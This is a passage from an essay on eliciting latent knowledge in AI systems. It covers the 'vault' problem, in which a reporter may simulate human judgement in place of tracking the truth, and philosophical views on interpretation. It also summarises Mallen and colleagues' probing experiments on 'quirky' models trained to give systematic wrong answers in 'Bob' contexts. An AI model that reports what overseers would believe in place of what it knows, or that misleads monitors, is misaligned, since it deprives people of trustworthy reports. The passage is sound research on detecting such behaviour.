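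A full permutation keeps even the new sentences in this test true, because it changes the meanings of "latitude" and "Lima" together. The probe's output for Lima stays the same, and so does every prediction about the network. This is no more troubling for a probe than for an atlas that gives the latitude of Lima. It is a problem about language in general, which experiments on networks can neither cause nor solve.

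A weaker argument applies to probes more directly. Bas van Fraassen, in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, imagines that we treat "water" as a foreign word and know only which samples people have classified as water or not water. If there are finitely many samples and infinitely many other things, an interpretation can fit every sample and still include or exclude any of the other things. Researchers with a list of labelled facts are in the same position. They can reject interpretations that treat the remaining cases arbitrarily, because those predict nothing, but several that follow a regular pattern may remain.

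The human simulator follows such a pattern. It makes a definite prediction for every new case, and it passes every held-out test that people can label. As the complexity penalty showed, simplicity doesn't clearly count against it. Naturalness doesn't either, because "what a careful person would conclude" is a reasonable concept, and tracking it would help a model trained on human writing. The vault problem is therefore much closer to the choice between "true" and "widely believed" than to Putnam's permutations.

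### Using what is inside

The two reporters give the same answers in training, but they compute them differently. In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson and Lewis both asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, but they disagreed about whether the interpreter may use evidence about the stranger's internal workings. As Chalmers explains, Davidson allowed only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the stranger, whom he called Karl, including what happens in his brain.

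Chalmers proposes a third version for AI, which he calls computational interpretation. Its evidence is the system's algorithm, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. Nobody has such detailed evidence about Karl's brain, but researchers can record almost all of it for a neural network. Chalmers would like them to build a "thought logging" system that uses these facts to list a model's goals and judgements as they change.

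In the vault, internal evidence could distinguish a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge from one that simulates a human, even without an example of undetectable tampering. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage. Researchers could keep both fixed, vary the predictor's other activations, and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the reporter is not translating the predictor's knowledge of the diamond. A change would be harder to interpret, since the reporter might be using an early variable that represents what people will believe. To rule that out, researchers would need to know which of the predictor's variables represents the diamond, which is the mapping they are trying to find.

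Lewis's reply to Putnam helps explain why internal evidence isn't just more theory. A mapping has to fit what the network does when researchers change its activations, and redefining the word "activation" doesn't change what happens. But some general theory still has to connect this evidence to beliefs, and Chalmers thinks no complete theory exists. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open.

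His example of an edited fact shows how unclear the evidence from use can be. Researchers edited a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". It then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it had acquired a new belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. The edit had changed something broader than one sentence but narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

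Another proposal is to train the reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, who would first study parts of the predictor and label what each part does. The reporter would then have to use the predictor's structure. But it would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes, and experts can't yet interpret most of a large network.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Whether a probe trained on easy cases finds the truth or a rival is also an empirical question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied it by training models to give wrong answers in some contexts. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, a quirky model answers correctly. When the name is "Bob", it makes systematic errors. (This Alice is reliable, unlike the anti-capitalist in the case on truth without labels.)

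Bob's errors follow rules that could be mistaken for honest confusion. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers based on whether it is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. When checking addition, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47. Mallen and colleagues made 12 sets of yes-or-no questions like these and trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models.

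They then trained linear probes on Alice's questions, where the labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say". On Bob's questions, these two descriptions give different labels. To make the test more like the vault, Mallen and colleagues trained some probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In the addition task, for example, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number.

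They scored each probe by the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that it recovered, as in the case on maps. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. On the hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53. The best method reached 0.79, so it recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or about 75% when calculated from unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

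Several methods used contrast pairs, the kind of paired texts that CCS relies on. These are the average shares recovered on Bob's hard questions:

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Difference in means | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
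| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The last two methods hardly need labels, so people could in principle train them on questions too hard to label. Training them on such questions made them much worse. They had the advantage of rarely matching the model's output instead of the truth.

The share of the gap recovered also varied widely by subject, around these averages. The best method recovered 92% for hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For capital cities and authors, the models had hardly learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling were almost the same and the shares were meaningless.

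The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's AUROC reached at least 95% of its best improvement over chance, using only questions like those it was trained on. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. The rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, so people could also apply it where they don't know the answers.

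These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The results are weaker evidence that a particular direction represents "true". Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, choosing only which end of the scale to call "true". They found that directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common, both for the truth and for the model's output.

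The experiment was also an easier test for the probes than the vault would be, because the models learned about cities and arithmetic in their original training and learned Bob's rules afterwards, in a short extra round. Changing more of the weights in that round lowered the best method's share from 76% to 69% in the models where Mallen and colleagues tried it. In the vault case, a model could learn how people judge footage at the same time as it learns what happens in the vault, and might represent both equally well. Some of the experiment's prompts asked whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the north, so the model's answer was arguably a correct report of Bob's opinion.

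Roger and colleagues (2023), as described by Mallen and colleagues, used a set-up closer to the vault. They trained models to predict measurements that can stand in for an outcome, then tested whether probes and further training could recover the outcome itself, using only examples where the measurements were accurate. But they did not train the models to represent the true outcome, so a failure might mean only that the models didn't represent it.

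Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require a "true" direction. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the pattern for a new question lay from the usual range. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse, at 0.69 to 0.90, on the three subjects where the models behaved similarly for Bob and Alice, which suggests it was responding at least partly to how the model reached its answer and not only to Bob's name. In the vault, such a detector could alert people that the footage has an unusual cause, but they would still have to find out whether that cause was a thief or a kind of plan the system had never tried before.
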